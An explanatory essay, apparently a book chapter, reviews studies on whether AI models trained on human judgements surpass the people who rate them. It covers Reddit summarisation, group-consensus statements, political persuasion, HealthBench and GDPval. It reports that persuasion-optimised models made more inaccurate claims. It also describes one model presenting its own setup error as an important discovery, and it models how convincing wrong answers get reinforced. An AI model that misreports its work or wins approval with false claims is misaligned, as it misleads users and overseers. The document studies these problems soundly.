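Text has no equivalent of a game score, so the best-known early result for language models depends on people's opinions throughout. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. People who write long posts there often add a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers first trained models to imitate these summaries. Hired labelers then made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, which the researchers used for preference training with a reward model.

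In 61% of cases, the labelers preferred the summary by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the poster's own. For a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. Training on comparisons therefore helped more than a tenfold increase in size. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons did better still. These models are tiny by today's standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. The experiment matters because people still cite it as a case of a model beating humans.

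Length could explain part of the result, because the models had learned to write longer summaries than the posters did, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts which of two summaries a labeler will choose, based on who or what wrote each one and how much longer one is than the other. When they used it to estimate what labelers would choose if the lengths were equal, the larger model's win rate fell by about five points, to around 65%.

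So the labelers judged the model's summaries to be better than the posters'. But the labelers, not the posters, were the raters, and the study has no summaries by the labelers to compare with the model's. Stiennon and colleagues considered having labelers write many good summaries so they could train another model to imitate them, but it would have cost too much.

The posters also had a different goal. The labelers judged how well a summary conveys the post to someone who can't read it, but a poster usually writes the TL;DR for people who have the whole post in front of them, and may only want to repeat the question or make a joke. In one example from the study, a young man asks for advice about a first date. His own summary says he is going to the beach, is terrified, and wants to know what to bring and do. The model's version adds that the date is tomorrow and that they are cycling there.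 These details make the model's summary more useful to someone who hasn't read the post, but they hardly matter to someone who has.

Another part of the study suggests that the labelers could have beaten the posters too. To test the reward model, the researchers asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, some written by posters and some by the imitating model. Other people, who didn't know which version had been edited, chose the improved one about 84% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the model's 65%, because an edited summary differs from the original in only a few words, and not all the originals were written by posters. Still, it shows that the labelers could often see what was wrong with a summary and fix it, so a model that beats the posters hasn't necessarily beaten the labelers.

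Results on news articles show even more clearly that human-written summaries can be a weak baseline. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their models on a standard set of CNN and Daily Mail articles, each paired with a human-written summary. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave these summaries an average of 5.54, but gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged. Part of the difference came from length, but the copied sentences still scored slightly higher after a correction for it.

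The researchers were surprised, so they checked a sample of 143 comparisons for labeler mistakes. In 20 of them, the labelers had strongly preferred the copied sentences, and for sensible reasons. Thirteen of the human summaries left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were originally "highlights" on the news sites and weren't meant to stand alone. Since copying three sentences can beat this human baseline, a model's win over it is poor evidence of superhuman summarising.

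The choice of judges also favoured the models. Labelers from the same group provided the training comparisons and judged the final summaries, so the reward model had tens of thousands of examples of what they liked, while the posters had never seen the labelers' instructions. The labelers' verdict may still be right. They agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and they scored the larger model's summaries higher for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the post. But their verdict can't reveal a blind spot they shared. Heavier training against an early reward model eventually produced summaries that even the labelers disliked.

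InstructGPT came a little closer to a comparison with its own raters when it beat a version trained only to imitate the contractors' written answers. But an imitation can be worse than the original. In the Reddit experiment, the large imitating model lost more often than it won against the people it had learned to copy. InstructGPT may therefore have beaten the imitation by more than it would have beaten the contractors, if it would have beaten them at all.

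## Is there a limit when success means winning people's agreement?

In some tasks, people's reactions define success instead of only being evidence of it. If a joke is meant to make an audience laugh and they laugh, it has worked, and the audience can't be mistaken about that. Drafting a compromise, changing someone's mind and pleasing readers are similar tasks. Summarizing a Reddit post is different, because a summary can misstate the post even if every labeler likes it.

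In the ceiling argument, judged quality is true quality plus the raters' error. If true quality means the raters' reaction, that error is zero, because raters can't share a blind spot about whether they themselves agree with something. Training can still go wrong, because people react differently on different days, a reward model predicts their reactions imperfectly, and the raters may differ from the people the model later has to please.

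We should therefore expect models to beat people at these tasks even if the ceiling argument is sound. The more defensible version of that argument limits models to the best work raters can recognise, and raters recognise every success here because success means winning their agreement. Writing something that wins agreement is much harder, since the writer has to guess how strangers will react. A model can learn from thousands of recorded reactions, write a dozen drafts and keep the most promising one. Silver and Sutton's argument allows for this, because a person's report that they agree with a statement is much like their report of how a cake tasted after eating it.

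### Statements that a divided group will endorse

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained DeepMind's language model Chinchilla to write statements that people with different political views would endorse. Participants in the UK worked in groups of four or five, and each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model used these opinions to draft statements for the whole group. Each participant then gave several drafts two ratings from 1 to 7, one for agreement and one for quality.

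Most preference training uses one reward model for everybody. This one predicted the reactions of individuals. It read the question, one person's written opinion and a draft, and put out a score for how likely that person was to agree. For a group of five it produced five scores per draft, which the researchers combined with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

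The predicted scores of the n members are u₁ to uₙ, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group. (When α is 1, the formula is undefined, so W is the nth root of the product of the scores instead.) Suppose three people's predicted scores are 7, 7 and 1 for one draft and 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first draft ranks higher when α is 0, because its average is 5 compared with 4.7, but the second ranks higher when α is large, because its lowest score is 4 compared with 1.

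The system wrote 16 drafts and kept the one with the highest W. Bakker and colleagues mostly used the average, and in a separate test the choice of α made no reliable difference to people's ratings. Participants agreed modestly more with the selected drafts than with unselected ones from the same model. The model had learned to write drafts from its own earlier statements that participants had rated highly for quality, so it had no human-written compromises to copy at this stage.

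To compare the model with people, the researchers showed each member of a group of four the other three members' opinions and three of the model's statements. Members preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time, or about 60% on topics unlike those in the training data. The opinions were easy to beat, because members wrote them to say what they thought, not to win the others over.

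Another test gives better evidence that the model had learned the task. The researchers withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling anyone. Those members agreed less with the resulting statements, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. Withholding opinions should have made no difference if the model had only learned to write bland text that anyone would accept.

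In rounds where members started on different sides, one of the model's statements won everyone's support 41% of the time. In some of the other rounds, there may have been no statement that everyone would have accepted, and better raters wouldn't change that.

### Against human mediators

Two years later, much of the same team had people do the same task as the model. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. Like the earlier system, it used Chinchilla and a reward model that predicted each member's preferences, but it chose among drafts by simulating a ranked-choice election. Members could criticise the winning statement, and the system would then revise it.

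For the comparison, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each one the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. (Neither side got to revise its statement after criticism.)

This comes much closer than the Reddit experiment to testing a model against its raters, because the mediators were similar to the people whose ratings trained the system. But the system won by a modest margin, and the mediators were not professionals, who might have beaten it.

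The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the mediators', and participants tended to favour longer statements. They still endorsed the machine's statements more after a correction for length. Another 155 raters, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not fairer as summaries of the group's opinions or better at including the minority view.

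Training on people's reactions probably contributed to the result. When Tessler and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, the same task with only written instructions, it seemed to do worse than their fine-tuned Chinchilla.

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. Suppose all five members of a group believe that crime has doubled when it has fallen. A statement that repeats the mistake could win all five endorsements, which would make it a complete success as a group statement.

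### Changing people's minds

In persuasion experiments, researchers ask participants how far they agree with a political position, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a model. They then compare the change with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants only report their own opinions, so they don't have to judge the model's output or know what changed their minds.

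Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 people in the UK and 19 language models. They tried two ways of training models to persuade. In one, models learned to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the other, a reward model learned from about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a person's view would move. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and used the one with the largest predicted effect.

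On open models, copying added a statistically insignificant 0.3 points, while choosing replies with the reward model added 2.3. This fits the earlier argument that learning from judgements can improve on existing behaviour more easily than imitation can. The reward model increased the shift in people's views produced by a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models averaged only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies may vary too little for selection to help much.

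The 2025 experiments compared conversation with an AI to a 200-word message written by AI, and conversation moved people 41% to 52% further. Those experiments included no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with humans. Participants chatted by text about one of ten UK policy issues, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

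| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| Debaters returning after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, arguing with the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 |
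| AI models | 6 | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves. Even so, after adjustment for chance, no individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI average. This result meets Cunningham's "best person" grade for the people in the study.

The AI models' lead depended on writing longer replies faster. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters, before coaching, wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The study used ordinary commercial models, so it doesn't show how much of their skill came from training on people's reactions.

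Most of the persuasion also wore off. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7, but neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision months later. So even when people's reactions define success, the timing of the measurement matters. A reward model that predicts how people feel straight after a conversation may select for changes of mind that don't last.

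### What happened to accuracy

The policy issues in these experiments had no agreed right answer, but the claims the models made about them could be true or false. In the 2025 study, most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points in open models. The training that only copied persuasive conversations raised it by about 5 points but didn't make the models significantly more persuasive. Accuracy dropped more after OpenAI's own later training of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. When the researchers told the March version to argue with facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight strategies they tried, 62% of its claims were accurate,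 compared with 78% under other instructions.

False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with claims presented as facts, and they may run out of reliable ones. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate, compared with about 70% for the combinations of model, instructions and training that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive.

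The 2026 study found that listeners did little to screen out false claims. Their sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

A reward based on changes of mind therefore gives a false claim about as much credit as a true one. Someone can correctly report that a conversation changed their view of immigration even if they picked up several false statistics from it. Their reaction is a very good measure of persuasion but a poor measure of truth, which is also why flattery or a confident wrong answer can earn approval. A model that wins people's agreement more often than a champion debater has shown that it is more persuasive, but the accuracy of its claims has to be checked separately.

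### Whose reactions count

Writing is harder to measure than persuasion because readers want different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, compete with AI models at writing passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors. The writers then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by an AI, without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. College-educated general readers also judged the pairs.

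A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), gives results by majority vote, with three writers and five general readers judging each pair. The table shows how often the majority preferred the AI passage.

| How the AI learned the style | Question | Writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and sample passages | Better written? | 17% | 56% |
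| Instructions and sample passages | Closer to the author's style? | 28% | 47% |
| Further training on the author's books | Better written? | 62% | 69% |
| Further training on the author's books | Closer to the author's style? | 81% | 80% |

The first row has the clearest disagreement. The AI was slightly better than trained writers at pleasing general readers, but much worse at pleasing other trained writers. Neither group was mistaken about what it liked, so whether the AI succeeded depends on which group it was meant to please.

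In the lower two rows, both groups preferred the AI. The writers had supplied the competing passages, so they collectively judged that a model wrote better than they did, at least in short imitations. The model, GPT-4o, had been trained to imitate the complete works of authors such as the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. This was not preference training, and the writers' ratings played no part in it.

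The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while writers paid more attention to narrative voice, imagery and syntax. One general reader complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences.

Other studies have found a similar split. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which ordinary readers favoured AI texts and others in which literary experts favoured professional writers. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers preferred the AI story in 67% of ratings. Some of these readers used a definition of kitsch based on fluency. They enjoyed the AI story in 80% of cases when they found it the kitschier of the two, and in 52% when they found the human story kitschier.

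Readers' reactions also depend on who they think wrote the text. In *Bot or not*, a study of 1,498 adults, readers rated an AI story as better than a human one, but they rated whichever story they read higher if they were told a person wrote it.

Choosing raters is therefore part of choosing the goal. The general readers in the literary study agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, while the writers agreed moderately well. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would probably learn the few tastes they shared, such as a liking for easy prose. Training a model against it could produce work that pleased more general readers but that the writers liked less.

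## Have models passed the experts who grade them in medicine and professional work?

Medical advice, contracts and budgets can be wrong even if everyone who reads them likes them. Most such work has no objective score, so researchers usually ask qualified professionals to grade it. OpenAI has built two large tests this way, HealthBench for medical conversations and GDPval for office work. Both have compared models' work with professionals' own.

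### What physicians want from a medical answer

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. For each conversation, physicians listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item, with negative points for harmful content. A language model then grades each answer against this list. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

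In an invented example, a parent asks about a baby with a fever. The criteria give 8 points for telling the parent to take the baby to a doctor today and 5 for asking how old the baby is, and they subtract 9 for recommending aspirin. An answer that only tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor today scores 8 out of 13, or 62%. If it also recommends aspirin, it scores −1.

Physicians write criteria instead of picking a favourite answer, so a confident tone alone doesn't raise the score. A longer answer can still score higher because it has more chances to meet a criterion.

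OpenAI also had physicians answer some of the questions themselves, and those who worked without AI scored well below the models. The comparison is rather unfair to the physicians, because they don't normally write long chat replies, and a correct reply of three sentences will miss many criteria that a page of text would meet.

Other physicians saw answers from models and tried to write better ones. Their versions scored higher than the answers from models available in September 2024, but not higher than those from models available in April 2025.

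This second result is more informative because the physicians started with the model's answer. They didn't have to compose a long answer or remember every relevant point, only find something wrong or missing and fix it. An expert who can't do that does no better than the model, even with its help. Labelers usually could do it with the Reddit summaries.

However, physicians can fail to raise a score for reasons other than having nothing to add. They may leave a long, competent-looking answer mostly alone because checking every claim is tedious. They may also improve an answer but lower its score, for example by correcting a drug dose that no criterion mentions and cutting a rambling paragraph that earned 5 points. An average change of zero could also mean that some physicians improved the answers and others made them worse. If the model and the profession share a mistaken belief, the physicians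 will leave the mistake in and the criteria won't penalise it.

Average scores also hide the worst answers, as they do for Go programs. The survey reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average. The models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. A doctor who gives slightly less complete answers but never overlooks an emergency might be better to ask than a model.

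### Newer medical tests

OpenAI now reports scores on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench for clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 conversations in which clinicians ask a model professional questions. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each case, and the scoring adjusts for answer length, so a model gains less by saying everything. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.5% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 58.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

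The announcement lists no score for physicians, so these figures compare models only with one another. A score of 63.4% doesn't mean that 63.4% of the answers were right, and it doesn't show whether a specialist would have scored higher or lower.

PhysicianBench comes closer to an independent measure. It tests models on 100 cases from 21 specialties that require working with electronic health records, and it checks their work at 670 points. At some points, a program checks whether the model left the patient's record in the correct state. At others, a grader applies written criteria to the model's reasoning and notes. The quality of the model's prose doesn't affect the program's checks, but someone still had to decide what the correct state was, and a treatment can fail even when the record is correct. The best measure would be the patient's later health, or a diagnosis confirmed by a biopsy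 or an operation.

HealthBench is therefore good evidence that by 2025 models had caught up with physicians at writing the kind of answer physicians ask for. It is much weaker evidence about diagnosis or treatment, where a physician also examines the patient, orders tests and later finds out whether the first guess was right.

### Office work in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers far more kinds of work. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total earnings that are done mostly on a computer. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors, private detectives and hotel concierges.

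The task writers had worked in their occupations for 14 years on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each turned a piece of real work into a request, usually with reference files, and supplied a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii needs an illustrated guide to booking guest houses, based on a list of steps and screenshots. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results come from 220 of them, which take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

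Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's product with the human one, without being told which was which, and explained their choice in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the graders rated as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. It is to the test's credit that a competitor's model came first. A conference poster for *GDPval* later put the top model at roughly 74%. The first row of the table below is the 2025 result for Claude Opus 4.1, and the other rows come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), an announcement from April of that year:

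| Model | Model wins or ties | Professional wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |

The middle column favors the models because it counts every tie as a success for them. A model that tied every comparison would score 100% without being better than the professional. The last column, which shows how often graders preferred the professional's work, is easier to interpret. They preferred it to Claude Opus 4.1's more than half the time, so in 2025 the best model was still behind. They preferred it to GPT‑5.5's in only 15.1% of comparisons. GPT‑5.5 therefore won more often than it lost unless more than about 70% of comparisons were ties, which is unlikely when graders are comparing two legal briefs or slide decks.

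GPT‑5.5 is no longer a leading model, but newer comparisons with professionals are hard to find. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran the GDPval tasks on that model and found that it took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Turn counts measure efficiency and don't show how either model would compare with a professional.

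Of Cunningham's grades of "superhuman", GDPval comes closest to testing whether a model beats the average professional. Each task compares the model's work with one person's. Even if a model beats the average lawyer, the best lawyer in the group might still beat it every time. But the person who did the human work also wrote the request, so they knew exactly what was wanted, while the model had to work that out from the text.

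### Can the graders be trusted?

Two graders who looked at the same pair of products agreed about 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. That isn't impressive, since graders who tossed a coin would agree 50% of the time, but it is close to the 73% agreement among the contractors who rated InstructGPT.

If the disagreement between graders comes from random error, it makes the leading models look worse than they are. Ignoring ties, if each grader independently picks the wrong product 18% of the time, two graders are both right in 67% of cases and both wrong in 3%, so they agree in about 70%, roughly the observed rate. A model whose work is better on 90% of tasks would then win 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 of its comparisons, or about 76%. Random error moves every result towards 50%, so it can't explain why professionals lost so many comparisons to GPT‑5.5.

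An error shared by the graders could explain these results, most obviously a weakness for polish. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that the results depended heavily on file type. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time with PowerPoint slides, 46% with PDFs and 45% with spreadsheets, but only 14% with plain text. GPT-5 also did worst on plain text, at 22%. The Decoder suspects that layout and design impressed the graders even when the content was no better, and that plain text removed this advantage.

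This inference calls for care because, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, tasks that call for plain text belong to different occupations from tasks that call for slides. The models might just be worse at the jobs that use slides. Formatting is also part of the work in many occupations, and a client can fairly complain about an unreadable slide deck.

The graders' written explanations also suggest that appearance didn't decide most comparisons. When graders preferred the professional's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't followed the instructions. Some models left out promised files or didn't use the data provided.

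Appearance did matter somewhat. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model, among other things, to check its work for correctness and to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from catching real mistakes. Even if all of it came from appearance, 5 points is small compared with the gap between 47.6% and 84.9%. But nobody has measured the effect of good formatting alone by having graders compare the same content with and without it.

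The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised the AI's work could have marked it down out of resentment or up out of curiosity, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

A win rate also doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a disaster. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that its work was usable but not as good as the professional's. In another 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first and thought the model had won. About 29% called the work bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that called it catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Catastrophes therefore made up at most about 2% of all GPT-5's work.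 A professional who failed that badly on one assignment in fifty would probably not keep the job for long, even if most of the rest were excellent. The April 2026 scores came without such a breakdown, so catastrophes could be about as common in the work that scored 84.9%, or much rarer.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval's choice of tasks. They think a test of the best models should concentrate on fields where those models matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, instead of selecting tasks according to each sector's share of the economy. They have a rival test to promote, but their point is fair if the aim is to track what the best models can do. GDPval's breadth is an advantage when comparing models with ordinary professionals.

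### When the instructions leave something out

The more serious objection is that GDPval gives the model everything it needs. The request describes the task, the files contain the data, and the model has one attempt, with no colleagues to ask and no client who changes their mind. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also excluded tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to people, which make up much of the work of lawyers and nurses.

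The researchers reply partly that real requests are often this clear. Professionals who graded the tasks thought that 89% of them were about as specific as requests at work. But one of the researchers' own experiments supports the objection. When they shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. They don't report a comparison with professionals given the same shortened requests. Professionals would presumably have done worse too, though people who know the job can often guess what a client wants.

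The models' win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer. They were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and some tasks take several days. The average over all 220 tasks therefore overstates how well those models would have done on a long project.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The models had to gather context and use tools on their own. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

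The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about what those models can't do. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one.

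A month later, Epoch repeated the exercise with the newest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees. Those two lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Models can beat professionals at GDPval and fail at Epoch partly because the two tests use different standards. A GDPval product only has to be better than one other person's, while an Epoch product has to be good enough to use. If a professional's first draft also needs revision, a model's product can win the comparison without being good enough to use. Hong and colleagues describe a 100% score as the point where it would be fine to automate the task, and employees' first attempts probably don't all reach that point.

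The kind of task explains more of the difference. Hong and colleagues found that the models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement or recognising patterns in examples. GDPval consists mostly of clearly defined work. The results from the shortened requests also support this explanation.

Epoch's test covers only 11 tasks at one small organisation, whose staff both set the standard and judged the results. Epoch also removed the task of making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops every task that models learn to do, it will contain only tasks they fail. The removed task is in a way the most convincing result in the study, since an employer saw the model's work and decided to use it.

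### How much checking costs

GDPval also measured how long professionals took to do the work and to judge it. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Judging was nearly four times as fast but still took almost two hours.

Suppose a professional lets the model try first, reviews the result and does the whole task over if it isn't good enough. If w is the share of the model's work that passes, the expected time is

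time = model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes

GPT-5 took four or five minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the total is about 360 minutes, which saves only 11% of the professional's time. With GPT‑5.5's win rate of 84.9% and the other numbers unchanged, the total would be around three hours. That is a large saving, but most of the remaining time goes into checking. Professionals who skipped the 109-minute check would miss the occasional catastrophic error.

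### Experts as graders, not as raters

The professionals who graded GDPval are usually not the people whose ratings trained the models. The results still allow an indirect inference about those raters, like the one drawn from the Atari agents that beat a game tester. A model that beats lawyers with 14 years' experience probably also beats most people who rate legal answers for a living. This inference fails if the developer hired equally experienced or better lawyers as raters.

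The results also don't show which training signal produced the skill. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions extra training aimed at professional work. GPT‑5.5's win rate probably has equally mixed causes. GDPval does show that the whole training process, which includes human ratings, has produced models that usually do at least as well as an experienced professional on a clearly described task.

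This refutes the idea that a model trained partly on human judgement must stay below expert level, but not the more careful argument that the limit is the best work people can recognise. HealthBench and GDPval both score a model by what experts recognise as good, so neither could detect work that is better than experts can recognise. Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit, because they can replace the human work with a stronger model's once the human work loses every time. But professionals would still have to pick the winner. If a model drafted a contract with a protection that no lawyer on the panel understood, the protection would not raise the model's win rate and might well lower it.

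## Can people judge work they could not do themselves?

The argument for a ceiling assumes that people can judge a task no better than they can perform it. Atari bowling was a clear exception, since the trainers could count fallen pins even if they played badly, but few tasks are that easy to judge. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the amount by which judging an answer is easier or more reliable than producing one.

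### How well people solve and grade

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had 195 American adults each solve three school maths problems and grade nine written solutions to other problems on a scale from 0 to 3. They counted a grade as correct if it gave a flawless solution full marks or a flawed one less than full marks.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8% |
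| Grading a flawless solution | 83.1% |
| Grading a solution with bad reasoning and a wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Grading a solution with bad reasoning and a right answer | 74.5% |

People graded answers about as reliably as they solved problems, and a little less reliably when a right answer came from bad reasoning. Grading was faster than solving but not clearly more accurate. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study of about 22 people, found a similar pattern in how participants judged their own abilities. On difficult problems, 73% felt able to find the answer and 68% felt able to verify one.

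Most of Sun's participants could solve most of the problems, and nobody graded a problem they had also tried to solve. The experiment therefore can't show how well people grade problems they would have got wrong. That ability matters most when a model is better than its raters.

### How much a judge improves the answers

For AI models, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap by how much a judge's verdicts improve a model's answers. If m is the model that answers and g is the judge, then

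gap(m, g) = J(m[w(u_g)]) − J(m)

Here J(m) is the average quality of m's answers, such as the share that are right. The judge gives each answer a score, u_g, and w turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The term m[w(u_g)] is m after its answers are weighted this way. With weights of 1 and 0, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. The judge can be m itself or another model, and the same formula works for a person.

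A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap. They divide the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement, then average over the questions.

Comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's can mislead. If a model is right 30% of the time, a judge who rejects every answer is 70% accurate but useless. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same measure as Song and colleagues and call it verifier gain. They tested 144 pairings of a solver with a judge, letting the solver try again until the judge accepted an answer. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, especially when they allowed ten attempts instead of three.

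By this measure, Sun's participants would make useful raters. Suppose a model solves 95% of similar problems. If people gave full marks to 83.1% of its right solutions and 19.7% of its wrong ones, as they did in the experiment, then 98.8% of the solutions with full marks would be right. People who solve 81% of the problems themselves could therefore improve a model that solves 95%. So even if people judge no better than they perform, this needn't limit a model to their level. But the calculation assumes the model's mistakes are as easy to spot as the ones in the experiment.

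### Convincing wrong answers

An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. A model answers 30% of questions correctly. A rater accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and developers retrain the model on the accepted answers until it reproduces their mix of right and wrong. If p is the model's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the rater accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then

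new accuracy = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The first round gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21), or 53%. The gap is 23 points, about a third of the missing 70 points. A second round brings the model to 75%. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, or about 2.7, so the model eventually gets almost everything right.

Now suppose that a quarter of the wrong answers are convincing, and the rater accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. The rater still accepts 30% of wrong answers overall, so the first round goes as before, but the results differ after that.

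| Rounds of retraining | Accuracy if wrong answers are all alike | Accuracy if some are convincing | Wrong answers the rater accepts (some convincing) | All answers the rater accepts (some convincing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 70% | 75% |
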